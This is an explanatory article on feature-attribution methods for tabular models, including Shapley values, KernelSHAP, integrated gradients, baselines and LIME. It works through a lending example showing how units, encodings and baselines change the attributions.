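# Explaining predictions on tabular data with categories, correlated features and different scales

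## Tables, models and feature attributions

In machine learning, each row of a table holds one case, such as a loan applicant, a card payment or a patient. Each column holds one attribute, or feature, such as income, type of employment or blood pressure. A model takes the features of a new row and predicts, for example, a credit score or the probability of a disease. A feature attribution assigns each feature a number that measures how much it contributed to that prediction.

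Businesses keep most of their records in tables. In *Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data Analysis*, O'Brien Quinn, Sedky and colleagues (2024) list loan processing, fraud detection, diagnosis and staff turnover among the uses of explanations on tabular data. They find it surprising that researchers have designed so few methods specifically for such data. Their search for articles on explainable AI from 2021 to 2023 returned 128, and twelve of these passed a filter for the word "tabular". Analysts therefore often explain tables with general-purpose methods or with methods first tried on images.

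### Kinds of column

A numerical column, such as income or age, holds quantities, and the differences between its values are meaningful. A categorical column, such as region or occupation, holds labels without an order. An ordinal column holds labels with an order. For example, a credit grade of A is better than a B, and a B is better than a C, but the grades don't measure how much better.

*Deep Learning within Tabular Data* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a row as a list of real numbers for the numerical columns, followed by a whole number for each categorical column, from 1 to the number of categories in that column. These whole numbers are only labels. If 1 stands for "north" and 3 for "west", west is not three times north, but a poorly designed model or explanation method can treat the codes as quantities.

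### The models

Linear models are the oldest family still in wide use. They multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results; logistic regression then turns the sum into a probability.

A decision tree splits the rows on one column at a time, for example by whether income exceeds 45,000 dollars, and bases its prediction on the branch where a row lands. Gradient boosting fits many small trees in sequence, each to the errors left by the earlier ones. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success of tree ensembles to these one-column splits, which handle mixed column types, missing entries and irregular scales. A split depends only on the order of the values, so replacing income with its logarithm leaves the same rows on each side.

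Neural networks pass the row through layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions. They usually need more preparation than tree-based models, because someone has to rescale the numbers and turn the categories into numbers. For years they trailed tree-based models on tables. By 2025 the better designs often matched or beat them, according to *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

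Tabular foundation models, the newest family, need no training on each new table. The best known, TabPFN, was trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026). An analyst gives the network the labelled rows together with the rows to predict, and it returns the predictions in a single pass without changing its weights. Because the labelled rows are part of the input, two banks that use the same network with different customer histories have two different models for the purpose of explanation.

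Every method now in the top ten on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, is either a tabular foundation model or an automated system that tunes and combines many models, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). TabPFN's limits have risen from 1,000 rows and 100 features in the first version to a million rows and 6,000 features in version 3.5.

Foundation models' lead is narrower on harder data. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares models on 142 datasets, including grouped ones, where the test rows come from a hospital or country absent from the training rows. Foundation models matched or beat the alternatives on most tables of up to 100,000 rows, but trees and conventional neural networks did better on grouped and large datasets. TabPFN-3.5 has since taken first place overall on that benchmark, although Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still do better on grouped, temporal and large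 datasets.

Results from medicine are more mixed. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared 21 models on 94 biomedical datasets. Foundation models reached the top five on 88 of them, but the best average rank of any single model was only about 8. Trees and classical models also often ranked near the top, and the linear ones need very little compute. Explanation methods for tables are therefore likely to be used on models from any of the four families, which favours methods that need only a model's outputs.

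### How a table differs from an image or a text

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that every pixel of a grey-scale image records the same kind of thing, an intensity. The columns of a table have no such common unit. Ren and colleagues give the example of the value 100 in a clinical table, which is meaningless unless the reader knows whether it stands for 100 kilograms or 100 millilitres. So "a small change to the input" has no obvious meaning for a table. Someone has to decide how many dollars of income count as much as one year of age, or as a move from temporary to permanent work.

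The order of columns in a table is also arbitrary, whereas adjacent pixels tend to belong to the same object and adjacent words to the same phrase. An explanation method for images can hide part of a picture by blurring it into its surroundings. To apply blurring to tables, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) had to shuffle the columns 1,000 times and average the results, so that no single ordering determined which features were blurred together. Columns can still be related by meaning. Age and date of birth, for example, contain almost the same information wherever they appear in the table.

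Tables have no natural blank value. Haug and colleagues contrast a pixel, where 0 is black and can plausibly stand for missing information, with a categorical column coded 0 to 3, where 0 is a category like any other. An explanation that treats this 0 as missing information compares an applicant with people in that category. Numerical columns have the same problem, since an income of zero describes an unusual applicant rather than one whose income is unknown.

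Finally, readers cannot check an attribution on a table by looking at it, as they can at least try to do with images. Early researchers judged image attributions by whether the highlighted pixels matched what people found salient, and a later test, the pointing game, compared the highlights with boxes that annotators had drawn around the object. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias in such checks, because a network may recognise a boat by the water around it. A list such as "income −0.2, employment −0.25" does not allow even this flawed check. A loan officer's sense that employment should matter more than income is a view about lending, not about what the model computed. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls it circular to judge attributions on real tables by their plausibility to experts or agreement with other methods, since no true attribution exists there to compare them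 with.

### Local and global attributions

A local attribution explains one prediction, such as why an applicant scored 0.8. A global attribution explains a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as which columns the lender's scores depend on. Averaging the sizes of many local attributions gives a global one, but a method can do well at one and poorly at the other. The method Katakam proposed ranked the features of individual synthetic rows more accurately than four established methods. Its averaged attributions came last of the five on a real table of incomes, though by a margin too small to matter in practice.

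### The Shapley value in a lending example

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the linear model

$$f = 0.02 \times \text{income} + 0.5 \times \text{permanent},$$

where income is in thousands of dollars and "permanent" equals 1 for permanent employment and 0 otherwise. The mean income of applicants is 50, and half of them have permanent jobs, so the average score is 1.25. One applicant earns 40, has no permanent job and scores 0.8. An attribution has to divide the shortfall of 0.45 between the two features.

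The most common answer comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share the proceeds of joint work among players whose contributions depend on who else takes part. In the transfer to models, the features are the players. A value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in all, the Shapley value of feature j is

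$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,M\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in expected output when feature j becomes known in addition to the features in S. The fraction is the probability that the features in S, and no others, come before j in a random ordering of all the features. The Shapley value is therefore the average of this change over all orderings.

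Applying the formula to the applicant requires a definition of v. The marginal version draws the unknown features from other applicants, regardless of the values of the known ones. When only income is known, employment still averages one half, so the expected score is 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05. When only employment is known, income still averages 50, so the expected score is 1.

| Known features | Expected score v(S) |
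|---|---|
| None | 1.25 |
| Income (40) | 1.05 |
| Employment (not permanent) | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Adding income first lowers the expected score from 1.25 to 1.05, and adding it second lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.80. Income therefore changes the score by −0.2 in either order, and employment changes it by −0.25 in either order. The marginal Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, −0.2 for income and −0.25 for employment, and they sum to the total change of −0.45 from 1.25 to 0.80.

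The order in which features are revealed makes no difference here because the score is a sum. It matters in an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), where the model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If 0 replaces any unknown value, the first feature revealed adds nothing and the second adds the whole output of 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each is credited with an average of one half.

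Shapley's case for the formula rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, that is, to v of all features minus v of none.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of other features receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

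Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with simple games whose value is 1 when every member of some set T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T get nothing under the dummy axiom, and each member of T gets an equal share, 1/|T|, by symmetry and efficiency. Every value function, after subtracting its value for no features, is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares for all of them. The proof establishes a unique formula for a given v, but it doesn't show which v an analyst should choose.

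### KernelSHAP

The formula requires v for every set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each added column, so twenty columns give more than a million sets. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) and KernelSHAP, an estimator that works on any model whose outputs one can query. The analyst supplies the model, the row to explain and background data, which is often a sample of the training table and provides replacement values for unknown features. The procedure then runs as follows.

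1. Draw a number of masks. A mask z is a list of ones and zeros that marks each feature as known or unknown.
2. For each mask, keep the explained row's values for the known features and copy the unknown ones from a background row. Run the model on the composite row, repeat with every other background row, and average the outputs. The average is the estimate of v for that mask.
3. Fit a linear surrogate model, $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j z_j$, to these averages by weighted least squares. The coefficients $\phi_j$ are the attributions.

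The weight of a mask with |z| known features is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}.$$

With ten features, a mask with one known feature has a weight of 0.1, and a mask with five has a weight of 1/700. Nearly empty and nearly full masks count most because they isolate a single feature's effect, either alone or on top of all the others. The weight is infinite for the completely empty and completely full masks, so the software instead requires the surrogate to match the average prediction exactly for the empty mask and the actual prediction exactly for the full one. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values when it uses all possible masks, while a sample of masks gives an estimate.

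Four background rows are enough to trace this in the lending example. They pair incomes of 40 and 60 with having and not having a permanent job. When the mask marks only income as known, the composites all have an income of 40, and their scores of 0.8, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.3 average 1.05. When it marks only employment as known, the scores are 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, which average 1. The surrogate must equal 1.25 when neither feature is known and 0.8 when both are, and coefficients of −0.2 for income and −0.25 for employment fit both averages exactly.

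For linear models, each attribution under the marginal value function equals the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean, here 0.02 × (40 − 50) and 0.5 × (0 − 0.5). The 2017 paper gives the starting value as the model's intercept, which is 0 for the lender, but it should be the average prediction, 1.25, so that the starting value and the attributions add up to the score. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact attributions quickly.

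The second step of KernelSHAP can produce unrealistic rows, such as a 25-year-old applicant born in 1950. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations, in which the unknown features follow their distribution given the known ones, but they assumed that features are independent to make the estimate practical. When features are correlated, the two approaches give different values, and researchers disagree about which to prefer.

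### What the formula leaves open

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and even the two-column lending model shows where the assumptions enter.

Attributions depend on the replacement values. Suppose the lender takes its background data only from approved applicants, who all have permanent jobs and earn 60 on average. The starting score is now 1.7, and the attributions become −0.4 for income and −0.5 for employment. These are twice as large as before, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. They now explain why this applicant scored below a typical approved customer, which may well be what a rejected applicant wants to know.

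Units matter less for the Shapley value itself. If the lender records income in dollars, the weight falls to 0.00002, the distance from the mean grows to 10,000, and the product is still −0.2. But the weight is now a thousand times smaller, so a method that uses slopes to measure importance gives a different answer. So does a method that measures the distance between two applicants by adding up the raw differences in each column.

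The number of players depends on how categories are encoded. If employment had three categories and the lender stored each as its own yes-or-no column (one-hot encoding), the formula would return three numbers for a single fact about the applicant.

Overlapping columns raise a similar grouping problem. Suppose the lender records income twice, once from the application form and once from a tax return, and the model gives each column a weight of 0.01. The applicant's value is 40 in both columns and the mean of each is 50, so each receives an attribution of −0.1. An analyst who lists the columns separately reports two minor factors beside employment's −0.25, while one who combines them reports −0.2 for income, as before.

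## Gradients, baselines and units of measurement

KernelSHAP needs only a model's outputs. If the model is a neural network, an analyst can also compute its gradient, the list of slopes that measure how fast the output changes with each input. One backward pass through the network yields every slope, so gradient methods take little compute. In Katakam's tests on synthetic tables, the simplest gradient method took a hundredth of a second per dataset, while a version of SHAP built for neural networks took 33 seconds.

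Researchers developed gradient methods largely on images, whose inputs all share one scale. These methods have two problems on tabular data. A gradient depends on the unit of its column, and the methods that cancel out the unit need a baseline, a reference row to compare with the row being explained.

### A slope carries a unit

The plain gradient attribution of feature j is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ at the explained row. For the lender's linear model, these derivatives are the weights, which depend on how the lender records income.

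| Unit of income | Slope for income | Slope for permanent employment |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.00002 | 0.5 |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviations (20,000 dollars) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All three versions give every applicant the same score, yet employment looks 25,000 times, 25 times or 1.25 times as important as income. Standardising employment as well can reverse the order. If the yes-or-no column is split evenly, its standard deviation is 0.5, so its slope falls to 0.25 and income comes first. A standardised gradient still depends on a unit, which is the feature's standard deviation among the applicants in the file. A lender whose applicants have more similar incomes would therefore get a smaller income slope from the same model.

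The gradient is also zero where a model's output levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. If a credit score stopped rising at an income of 100,000 dollars, the gradient would attribute none of the score to income for someone earning 150,000 dollars.

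### Gradient times input

Multiplying the slope by the feature's value cancels the unit:

$$a_j = x_j \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

If a column's values are multiplied by c and the model is adjusted to keep its predictions the same, the slope is divided by c, so the product of slope and value doesn't change. For the applicant who earns 40,000 dollars, income gets 0.8 whether it is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. Employment gets 0 because the applicant's value in that column is 0.

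That zero results from an arbitrary choice of coding. Suppose the lender records "temporary" instead of "permanent", with 1 for applicants who have no permanent job. The model becomes 0.5 + 0.02 × income − 0.5 × temporary. Every score stays the same, but the applicant's employment now gets −0.5. Adding a constant d to a column does not change the slope but adds d times the slope to the product, so the attribution depends on where the column's zero lies.

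In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on images of handwritten digits with pixels coded from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for pixels coded from −1 to 0, changing only the constants in the first layer to absorb the shift. The two networks had identical predictions and gradients, but gradient times input produced different saliency maps. The team could even choose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

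### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a method that deals with flat regions and makes the reference point explicit. Integrated gradients start from a baseline row x′, move in a straight line to the explained row x, and average the slopes met on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the explained row. Software typically approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. In the example of the function that levels off, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

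The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ if the model's output has no jumps along the line from $x'$ to $x$ and has a slope at all but a finite number of points, as in standard neural networks. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the slope for feature $j$ times $x_j - x'_j$. Integrating this rate gives $f(x) - f(x')$, and integrating each feature's term gives that feature's attribution.

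Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still divide the same total differently. Suppose a loan limit is the smaller of the amount the applicant's income supports and the amount the collateral covers. The baseline is 0 for both, and the applicant's amounts are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole limit of 1 to income, because it supports the smaller amount, whereas Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same numbers, consider a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

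### Which attributions survive a change of units

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, require that an attribution to temperature be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Integrated gradients meet this requirement because converting a column and its baseline from x to cx + d multiplies the difference $x_j - x'_j$ by c and divides the slopes by c, while d cancels out.

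If the baseline is left at zero, a feature's contribution can change with its unit of measurement. In a model with a weight of 0.1 per degree Celsius, a patient's temperature of 38 °C contributes 3.8 relative to a baseline of 0 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperature is 100.4 degrees and a zero baseline is about −18 °C, so the contribution rises to about 5.6.

Marginal Shapley values stay the same under a much wider range of transformations, because they depend only on the model's outputs for rows that combine the explained row with background data. If we apply any one-to-one transformation to a column, such as taking its logarithm or relabeling its categories, and convert the fitted function and the background rows to match, each combined row corresponds to an old one with the same output. The value v(S) is therefore unchanged for every set S, and so are the attributions.

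Integrated gradients lack this property, because a straight path from the baseline to the row becomes curved when a column such as income is put on a logarithmic scale. Consider a model that multiplies two columns, with a baseline where both equal 1 and a row where both equal 3. The output rises from 1 to 9, and integrated gradients give each column 4. If the first column is put on a logarithmic scale, integrated gradients give it 4.36 and the second column 3.64, while the Shapley values stay at 4 and 4.

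| Attribution | New scale | New zero point | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changes | same | changes |
| Gradient times input | same | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline converted | same | same | can change |
| Marginal Shapley value, background converted | same | same | same |

The guarantee for Shapley values requires converting each background row separately. It no longer holds if an analyst replaces the rows with a single average row, because the average depends on the scale used. Incomes of 40 and 60 average 50, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to an income of about 49.

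It also assumes that the model is the same function as before. A lender who converts the data and then retrains may get a different function. Many training procedures penalise the sum of the squared weights to prevent overfitting. With income in thousands, its weight of 0.02 adds 0.0004 to that sum, and with income in dollars it adds one-millionth as much. The penalty therefore shrinks the income weight when income is in thousands but has almost no effect on it when income is in dollars. If the attributions differ after retraining, they may be correct descriptions of two different models.

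A score can also be designed so that a column's unit and zero point don't affect it. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) does this by centring each feature and the model's output, then rating the feature by how consistently the two move in the same direction across rows. But the method never re-runs the model on altered rows, so a column that the model ignores can rate highly if it moves together with one that the model uses.

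### Choosing a baseline

The applicant's income of 40,000 dollars adds 0.8 to the score when the baseline is zero income, but subtracts 0.2 when the baseline is the mean income of 50,000 dollars. Both figures are correct. The first measures how much the score rises because the applicant has this income rather than none, and the second measures how much it falls because the applicant earns less than average.

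A feature that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients split the output equally between the features when the baseline is (0, 0), as the Shapley value does, but attribute all of it to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0). Koenen and Wright (2024) warn in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that someone could pick a baseline to make chosen features look important or irrelevant.

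Sundararajan and Najmi consider it legitimate for a lender to set the baseline's age equal to a rejected applicant's. The applicant can't change their age, and this baseline confines the explanation to features they can act on. That may suit the applicant, but it would hide any effect of age from an auditor checking for discrimination.

Rules for finding a neutral baseline don't give a single neutral choice for tabular data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan advise using a baseline where the model's output is near zero, such as a black image. For the lender, that is a person with no income and no permanent job, whose score of 0 is the lowest possible rather than neutral. Haug and colleagues describe a proposal by Izzo and others to put the baseline on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided, but many rows lie on that boundary. If the lender approves scores of 1 or more, an applicant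 with 50,000 dollars and no permanent job is on the boundary, and so is one with 25,000 dollars and a permanent job. Our applicant falls 0.2 short of the first because of income alone, whereas compared with the second, income adds 0.3 and employment subtracts 0.5.

Many analysts use the zero vector as the baseline, but its meaning depends on how the columns were prepared. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026), for instance, computes integrated gradients from a zero baseline. This baseline would be a patient with every measurement at zero if the columns were raw, but an average patient if they were standardised, because standardisation subtracts each column's mean.

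An average patient or applicant is a reasonable baseline for numerical columns, but categorical columns have no meaningful average. The lender's average applicant, for example, is half permanently employed, which no real applicant can be. If regions carry the codes 1 for north, 2 for south and 3 for west, the average of north and west is 2, the code for south.

Expected gradients compute integrated gradients from many background rows and average the results, instead of using the average row as the baseline. Every baseline is therefore a real applicant with a real category. For the lender's linear model, expected gradients equal the marginal Shapley values, −0.2 and −0.25.

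The path between two real applicants still passes through values that nobody has, such as 0.4 of a permanent job, and the training data don't show how the model should behave there. Suppose one model computes income × permanent and another computes income × permanent². They agree on every possible applicant, since 0 and 1 equal their own squares. From a baseline of (0, 0) to a row of (1, 1), integrated gradients attribute half of the first model's output to each feature, but one third of the second model's output to income and two thirds to permanent employment. The Shapley values are one half each for both models. This is a strong reason to prefer a method that evaluates yes-or-no columns only at 0 and 1.

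Haug and colleagues compared six kinds of baseline on five tables, using four attribution methods. They masked the most highly attributed features with noise and measured how far the model's accuracy fell, reasoning that a good attribution should identify the features whose loss reduces accuracy most. No baseline was best in every case. Averages over training rows generally did well, as did the explained row with random noise added. Values drawn uniformly from each column's range, or taken from the most distant row in the data, often did no better than chance, perhaps because they produce rows unlike the data. A constant baseline was also competitive. However, the team had standardised the numerical columns, so a constant of zero would have meant average values there, and the result doesn't support using zero on raw data.

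*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tailors the baseline to each patient by altering the patient's own data to look clinically normal. On three medical datasets, this gave more localised and clinically relevant attributions than conventional baselines but required more computation. However, clinical relevance is partly a judgement of plausibility, which Katakam calls a circular standard.

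### Trees and category embeddings

A decision tree's output is constant between splits and jumps at them. If a tree splits at an income of 45,000 dollars, a raise of one dollar or a thousand doesn't change the score of an applicant who earns 40,000. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the split, where it doesn't exist. Integrated gradients average these zeros and attribute nothing to income, even when the baseline is on the other side of the split and has a different score.

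In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022), Feng, Zhou and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo therefore recommend the Shapley value with a single baseline row as the more general tool for tables. It compares the model's outputs before and after a feature switches to its new value, so it includes any jump in between. They proved that it agrees with integrated gradients for smooth models that are sums of one-feature functions, and for plain products of features. The two methods can differ for other interactions, such as the maximum of two features. The differences were modest in simulations with fitted neural networks, so little is lost by choosing baseline Shapley, which also works on tree models.

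A neural network's output has no defined slope with respect to a category such as "north" or "west", because no values lie between the labels. Many networks first convert each category into an embedding, a short list of numbers learned in training, and the output does have slopes with respect to those numbers. An analyst can compute integrated gradients for each number and add the results to get one attribution for the category.

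If a category is represented by an embedding, the baseline must be an embedding too. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding for text, but in a table this may not match any category. Using the embedding of a real category makes the comparison clearer, for example between temporary and permanent work, although the path between the two embeddings still passes through points that represent neither category.

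*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) explains predictions on clinical tables using gradients for numerical columns and attention weights for categorical ones. Attention weights control how much the network draws on each column when summarizing the row. The paper acknowledges that these weights can be noisy for individual patients. They also represent shares of attention rather than amounts of predicted risk, so a weight of 0.3 for sex isn't comparable to a gradient score of 0.3 for blood pressure.

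### Tests on tabular networks

Koenen and Wright generated tables in which every feature had a known effect, trained networks on them and correlated the attributions with the true effects across 1,000 test rows. Plain gradients failed for every type of effect. This is unavoidable for a linear effect, because the slope is the same for every row while the effect varies with the feature's value. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but worse on nonlinear ones.

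Data preparation mattered most for methods with a zero baseline. On raw columns, or columns divided by their largest absolute value, these methods gave worse and less stable attributions as the effects grew more complex. Using each feature's mean as the baseline fixed this, and integrated gradients then matched the Shapley-based methods almost exactly. Koenen and Wright conclude that much of the reported disagreement between attribution methods comes from their baselines. Their simulated features were uncorrelated and did not interact, so more disagreement may remain on real tables.

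Katakam's 2026 benchmark included interactions and used networks with 20 standardised features, most of them irrelevant. It used rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well each method ranked the features of individual rows.

| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
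| SHAP for neural networks | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Katakam's method | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Integrated gradients barely improved on gradient times input here, because standardisation had already set both methods' reference points at the mean, removing one of the main differences between them. SHAP, which averages over 200 background rows, did better on all three tasks, even though the "true" attribution on the last two was a slope multiplied by a value, which should favour gradient methods.

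Katakam's own method multiplies each gradient by a matrix of average products of gradients over the training rows, which keeps the directions in which the model's slopes are consistently large. The matrix makes the attributions depend on the features' units again. With a single feature, the attribution is proportional to the cube of the slope times the distance from the mean, so recording the feature in units a tenth as large would divide the attribution by 100. The method's results therefore hold for standardised columns but would not carry over to raw ones.

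In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build small networks by hand so that they know the correct attributions exactly. One test uses features for which zero is informative, such as heart rate, where 0 means the heart has stopped. Gradient times input must fail this test because it multiplies the gradient by zero, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline fails for the same reason. In another test, the weight of a numerical feature depends on a category, as when salary counts differently for younger and older clients.

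The evidence favours plain gradients when the task is to predict what a small change would do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) tested methods on five standard tables and on images, with tasks such as finding which feature a person should change to get a different decision. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost all experiments, and plain gradients did much better on some tasks. A rejected applicant who asks whether a slightly higher income would help is asking about the model's gradient with respect to income. The answer still needs a unit, because a raise of $1 is very different from a raise of $20,000.

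## Distances between rows in LIME and counterfactual explanations

Two widely used explanation methods, LIME and counterfactual explanations, need a measure of distance between rows. LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the predictions for rows near the one being explained. A counterfactual explanation describes the nearest row that would receive a different decision. In a table, the distance has to combine years, dollars and job types into one number.

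### Putting years, dollars and job types on one scale

The Euclidean distance between two rows is the square root of the summed squared differences across columns. On raw values, someone 40 years older than a given applicant is 40 units away from them, and someone who earns 500 dollars more is 500 units away, so the older person counts as nearer. If the standard deviations are 12 years and 20,000 dollars, dividing each column by its standard deviation changes these distances to 3.3 and 0.025, which reverses the order.

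Categories have no numerical differences to scale, so most distances count a match as 0 and a mismatch as 1. This implicitly sets how much a mismatch counts relative to a difference in each numerical column. For example, if income is divided by its standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, a different job type counts as much as a 20,000-dollar difference in income.

Gower distance, which dates from 1971, is a common choice for mixed tables. In the version given in *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024), it averages one term per column. A categorical column contributes 0 or 1, and a numerical column contributes

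$$d_j = \frac{|x_j - y_j|}{\max_j - \min_j}.$$

A different job type now counts as much as the income gap between the poorest and richest applicants in the file, which is 200,000 dollars if incomes run from 10,000 to 210,000 dollars. This equivalence also depends on extreme rows. Adding one applicant with an income of 2 million dollars would make income differences between the other applicants count only about a tenth as much.

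*Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) showed in simulations that Gower distance gives much more weight to categorical columns than to numeric ones. The lending example shows why. Two random applicants differ in employment half the time, so that column contributes 0.5 on average. If incomes are normally distributed, theirs differ by about 22,600 dollars on average, which contributes only 0.11.

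*Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024) constructs distances intended to remove this bias. But even a rule that sounds fair equates a difference in one column with some amount of difference in another. If the analyst rescales the columns so that income and employment contribute equally to the distance on average, a different job type adds as much distance as an income difference of about 45,000 dollars.

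| Rule | Income difference that equals a change of job type |
|---|---|
| Divide income by its standard deviation | 20,000 dollars |
| Equalise the average contributions | 45,000 dollars |
| Gower distance | 200,000 dollars |

*Mixed-type Distance Shrinkage and Selection for Clustering via Kernel Metric Learning* (2023) describes two other distances. One replaces Gower's range with the standard deviation, and the other has a single adjustable weight for all the categorical columns. *LIME and Neighborhood* cites Huang's recommendation to set this kind of weight to the average standard deviation of the numerical columns. If those columns are standardised, the weight is 1 and the rate is again 20,000 dollars.

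### How LIME explains a row

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. Like KernelSHAP, it runs the model on altered rows and fits a weighted linear surrogate to the outputs, but chooses the rows and weights differently. LIME's documentation and the code in *lime tabular* give the following default procedure for tables.

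1. Split each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The analyst has to declare which columns are categorical, because the software treats all others as numerical, including a region coded 1 to 3.
2. Generate 5,000 rows. In each column, independently of the others, draw a bin or category according to its frequency in the training data. For a numerical column, then draw a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the bin.
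3. Run the model on these rows.
4. Recode each row as ones and zeros, with a 1 wherever it falls in the same bin or category as the explained row.
5. Weight each row by its proximity to the explained row.
6. Fit a linear regression to the ones and zeros, with a small penalty on large coefficients (ridge regression), and report up to ten features.

The weight in step 5 comes from a kernel, a function that falls as distance grows. The default distance is Euclidean, so a row with m mismatched columns is √m away. With M columns in all, its weight is

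$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{m}{2w^2}\right), \qquad w = 0.75\sqrt{M},$$

where w is the kernel width.

This distance depends only on whether two incomes fall in the same bin, not on how many dollars separate them. If one bin runs from 36,500 to 50,000 dollars, applicants earning 37,000 and 49,000 are at distance 0 on income, while applicants earning 49,000 and 51,000 are as far apart on income as two people with different job types are on job type.

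The neighbourhood is also very wide. A row that differs from the applicant in every column still has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, and a typical generated row falls outside the applicant's bin in three quarters of the numerical columns. Default LIME therefore describes how the model behaves across most of the data, although the "L" stands for "local". Because it draws each column separately, many of its rows may be implausible, a problem it shares with KernelSHAP.

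If analysts switch the binning off, LIME draws numerical values from a normal distribution and measures distance in standard deviations. By default, that distribution is centred on the column's mean instead of the applicant's own value.

### What the coefficients measure

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, derived the values that the coefficients approach as the number of generated rows grows. For a linear model with weight $\lambda_j$ on column j, the coefficient is

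$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\,\bigl(\text{mean of column } j \text{ in the row's own bin} - \text{average of its means in the other bins}\bigr).$$

The applicant who earns 40,000 dollars and has no permanent job is in the second of four income bins. If the generated incomes in these bins average 23, 44, 56 and 77 thousand dollars, the mean for the other three bins is 52 thousand, so the coefficient for income is 0.02 × (44 − 52) = −0.16. For the category "not permanent", the same calculation gives a coefficient of 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5.

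Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that, with binning off, a numerical coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the training data. For the lender, that coefficient is 0.4, the same as the slope for standardised income.

| Method | Income | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| LIME with quartile bins | −0.16 | −0.5 |
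| LIME without bins | 0.4 | −0.5 |

All three rows describe the same prediction by the same model. The Shapley values compare the applicant with the average, whereas LIME's default coefficients compare the applicant's bin or category with the others. LIME's figure is therefore twice the Shapley value for a column split evenly between two categories, but only a third larger for a column with four equal bins. This makes employment look three times as important as income instead of slightly more important.

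Without bins, the coefficient for income is positive even though this applicant's low income reduces the score, because the coefficient measures the effect of earning more. A chart that ranks it beside employment's −0.5 compares a slope with a difference between two groups.

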